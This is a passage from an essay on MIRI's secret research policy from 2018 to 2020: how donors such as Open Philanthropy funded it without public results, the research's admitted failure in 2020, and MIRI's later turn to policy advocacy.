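The appeal discussed the new policy, so attentive donors knew they might not find out what they were paying for. It also listed some recent agent foundations results, which MIRI called relatively small compared with two papers still to come. One was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper Larks thought excellent, which came out in 2019. The other, by Soares, was on how an agent could trust the successors it builds, and MIRI promised it "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Soares had stumbled on a solution to the original version of this problem while working mainly on the new research,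 which was about as close as donors came to hearing of a concrete result from that work.

### What Open Philanthropy relied on

The large funders also kept funding MIRI. In April, MIRI (2019) announced $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and a two-year grant of $2,112,500 from Open Philanthropy, which raised its grant to $2,652,500 that November. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750. For that year alone, MIRI (2020) reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from everyone else.

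The published reasons for Open Philanthropy's grants don't show that it had read the private research and liked it. If it had, small donors could have relied on its judgement, which was one of the remedies Larks had considered.

A committee of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers set the size of both grants. As Open Philanthropy explained in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019), the members read material the charities submitted, met to discuss it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. It used this system for some of its largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

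Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and it repeated this sentence for the 2020 grant. Its main new reason in 2017 had been one machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction, a result from 2016. It had added that it would not normally make such a large grant on that basis alone, and that it also valued MIRI's thoughtfulness, its history in the field, its distinctive views and the values the two organisations shared. So the stated case for funding MIRI in 2019 and 2020 still rested partly on the 2016 result and otherwise on trust in the people. Open Philanthropy did not mention any private results in making that case.

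The committee may still have seen some of the secret research. MIRI had shown Open Philanthropy its logical induction work in confidence in 2016, and the new policy allowed it to share findings with chosen groups. But donors could not tell from the grant pages whether MIRI had shared any findings with the committee, or what the committee thought of them.

Open Philanthropy also warned donors against relying on it too heavily. It admitted that it was giving these charities less oversight and vetting than it would have liked, and it believed that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations "have been deeper than is actually the case". The warning covered the whole group, but MIRI was probably the charity that donors most needed someone else to have examined closely.

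There was some danger that each donor would rely on the others to have checked MIRI's work. MIRI wrote in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that Open Philanthropy might increase its support if MIRI could raise enough elsewhere to keep Open Philanthropy's share to half or less. This makes some sense as a safeguard, since other donors have to be convinced too, but it is much weaker if they give because they assume Open Philanthropy has checked. In any case, by 2020 Open Philanthropy was providing roughly two thirds of the money MIRI reported receiving.

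One of Larks' readers was patient for a different reason. He wrote that he didn't understand MIRI's earlier work during the roughly four years its researchers spent on it, but eventually came to appreciate it, so he was willing to wait again. This is a reasonable way to judge people with a record, although during the earlier work the researchers had published papers that anyone could try to check.

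### Exceptions to the policy and life inside it

Some MIRI researchers continued to work in public. Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he explained that his research would stay public by default, an exception he and MIRI had agreed was reasonable. He thought the work required sharing ideas with other safety researchers and with the machine learning field. He would check each result for possible harm before publishing and would try to release anything that did not pose a meaningful risk.

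Hubinger worked on inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it for. Larks praised his 2020 comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Outsiders could read this work and form an opinion of Hubinger, but they could learn very little from it about whether MIRI's Haskell programmers were making progress. MIRI cautioned that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

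The people doing the private research knew the most about it. MIRI was still attracting experienced engineers, including Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at Google and OpenAI, and its team was at its largest in 2020. Skilled people with other options stayed to work on the research, which suggests they believed in it. But like MIRI's generosity in talking to Larks, this is only evidence that they were sincere, not that the research was good.

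They may also have known less about each other's work than outsiders would suppose. Jessica Taylor, who was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect advanced AI sooner. Many of her colleagues had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. Researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

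One argument for such rules is that an organisation that waits until it has a dangerous secret may be too late to start keeping it. But the rules seem to defeat the 2018 policy's aim of letting colleagues share ideas freely. Taylor left before MIRI announced that policy, so MIRI may have relaxed the rules by then. If it hadn't, a typical employee could have vouched for only a small part of the research, and the executives who could see all of it were also the people asking for money.

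Taylor wrote her account four years later, and most of it concerns mental health crises around MIRI, including her own. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, strongly disputed her explanation of those crises and blamed the influence of a group critical of MIRI. They disagree mainly about what harmed people, and their dispute gives little reason to doubt her description of the rules about secret projects.

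### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research "to die soon", and that some staff hoped it might eventually lead to a way to attack every basic alignment problem. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results so far.

Larks noticed that MIRI was reporting slower progress than it had expected, but gave this little weight because he thought differences in how well organisations say they are doing mostly reflect how optimistic or "salesy" they are. That is a good reason not to rank charities by their own reports, but a weaker reason to ignore a change in one charity's reports, because an organisation that is always optimistic should sound about equally optimistic every year. MIRI had gone from excitement to disappointment in thirteen months, and it had no obvious motive to exaggerate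 the disappointment. With hindsight, that change was probably the best public evidence about the secret research.

A year later MIRI gave up on the project as a main focus. Soares wrote in the December 2020 report that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep working mainly on it. He wasn't sure why it had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed.

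Part of the trouble was that the work was moving too slowly. Soares thought the field had to solve alignment before somebody built AGI, so a project that was too slow was worth dropping for one that might finish in time. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory. MIRI let some staff try to rescue the work, while others moved to different experiments or left. It had no replacement plan yet, and its leaders were as pessimistic as before about most of the approaches popular elsewhere.

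Work on agent foundations continued, and the report picked out two pieces of public work as the most interesting of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you are considering. Both deal with difficulties that Emmy, the agent who is part of the world she reasons about, would face.

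Larks had just published his 2020 review when the news came out, and he added a note on 25 December. He described the failed research as work on "fundamental agent foundation 'deconfusion'". That description combines two programmes, and MIRI was scaling back only one of them, the software-based research it had begun in 2017. A MIRI employee explained this to another reader who had used "agent foundations" in a similarly broad way.

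Larks had read MIRI's work closely for years, but he could not reliably tell from its public statements which of its two main programmes had failed. The mistake was easy to make, since both programmes aimed at deconfusion, and Larks wrote that he hadn't had time to take in the news fully.

### What the failure is evidence of

The research failed, but that is only weak evidence that Larks was right not to pay for it, because ambitious research usually fails, whoever does it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good group succeeds at a project like this 20% of the time and a poor group 2% of the time. A donor who was 50% confident that MIRI was a good group should have become 91% confident if the project had succeeded. After a failure, the donor's confidence should fall only to about 45%. Larks argued in 2018 that he couldn't tell which kind of group he was funding, and knowing that the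 research failed barely helps him tell.

Some people inside MIRI still defend bets of this kind. In the comments under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), Sabien described a large research push that produced essentially nothing, and called it "absolutely the right bet" because the idea had a chance of being amazing. He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, which doesn't quite fit the 2017 research directions, so he may have meant a later project or misremembered the dates. He also thought MIRI's staff were fairly accurate when they estimated the percentage chance that a project would work. That would be a good defense of the bet if MIRI had published the estimates, but in 2018 it had said only that its approach had "a shot".

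Whether openness would have helped depends a lot on which of Soares's explanations is correct. If MIRI carried out the project badly, experienced engineers elsewhere might have noticed. If the theory was flawed, a critic might have found the flaw. Charlie Steiner had doubted the central aim from the public description alone. If the problem was too hard, outside readers could at most have persuaded MIRI to stop sooner. Openness would also have taken up some of the research time that Soares wanted to protect.

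The complaint about slowness is some evidence against the policy, because MIRI had expected secrecy to speed up its research considerably, though the work might have gone even more slowly in public. MIRI may also have needed more challenge to its ideas. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved out of Berkeley to live and work together in the countryside. MIRI reported that they then got feedback faster, ran experiments that bore more directly on their disagreements, and changed course more often. The biggest change was that the 2017 research directions stopped being the main focus. If new living arrangements could help MIRI see that the project wasn't working, perhaps a few well-chosen outside reviewers could have done so earlier.

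MIRI told donors that its largest project had mostly failed, and it held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted clearer plans before asking for money. This counts against the idea that it was acting in bad faith, since a charlatan with secret research and willing funders has every reason to keep announcing steady progress. MIRI's leaders also had not deceived themselves indefinitely.

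Larks' worry that talented teams could spend years on fruitless work in isolation holds up better, since it is close to what happened. MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020, though only part of it went on this research. It was candid about the failure only at the end of that period, too late to help people who had already donated. Readers also had to take the failure on trust, because the report contained no technical account of what the researchers had tried. For the same reason, another group with similar ideas could not learn from it which ones to avoid.

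### MIRI's later work

MIRI did not find another research programme that its leaders were willing to commit to fully. It scaled back, and its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. In early 2024 Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment research could progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

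Much of this new work is public by nature. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book arguing for such a halt, and MIRI's governance staff drafted an international agreement to bring one about. MIRI's updates in October 2026 were about policy and public warnings, though it had continued to support a little technical research. Donors can read the book and the draft agreement themselves, even if they can't easily measure their effect on governments.

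The argument about disclosure resumed when MIRI held its 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years. A reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, with at least a rough description of any projects too dangerous to discuss. Sabien replied that MIRI wanted donors who would back a range of unusual experiments, many of which would come to nothing, without a full justification of each. He wrote that people who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less money. The reader answered that many other charities changed their plans just as often and still had to explain what their past projects had achieved.
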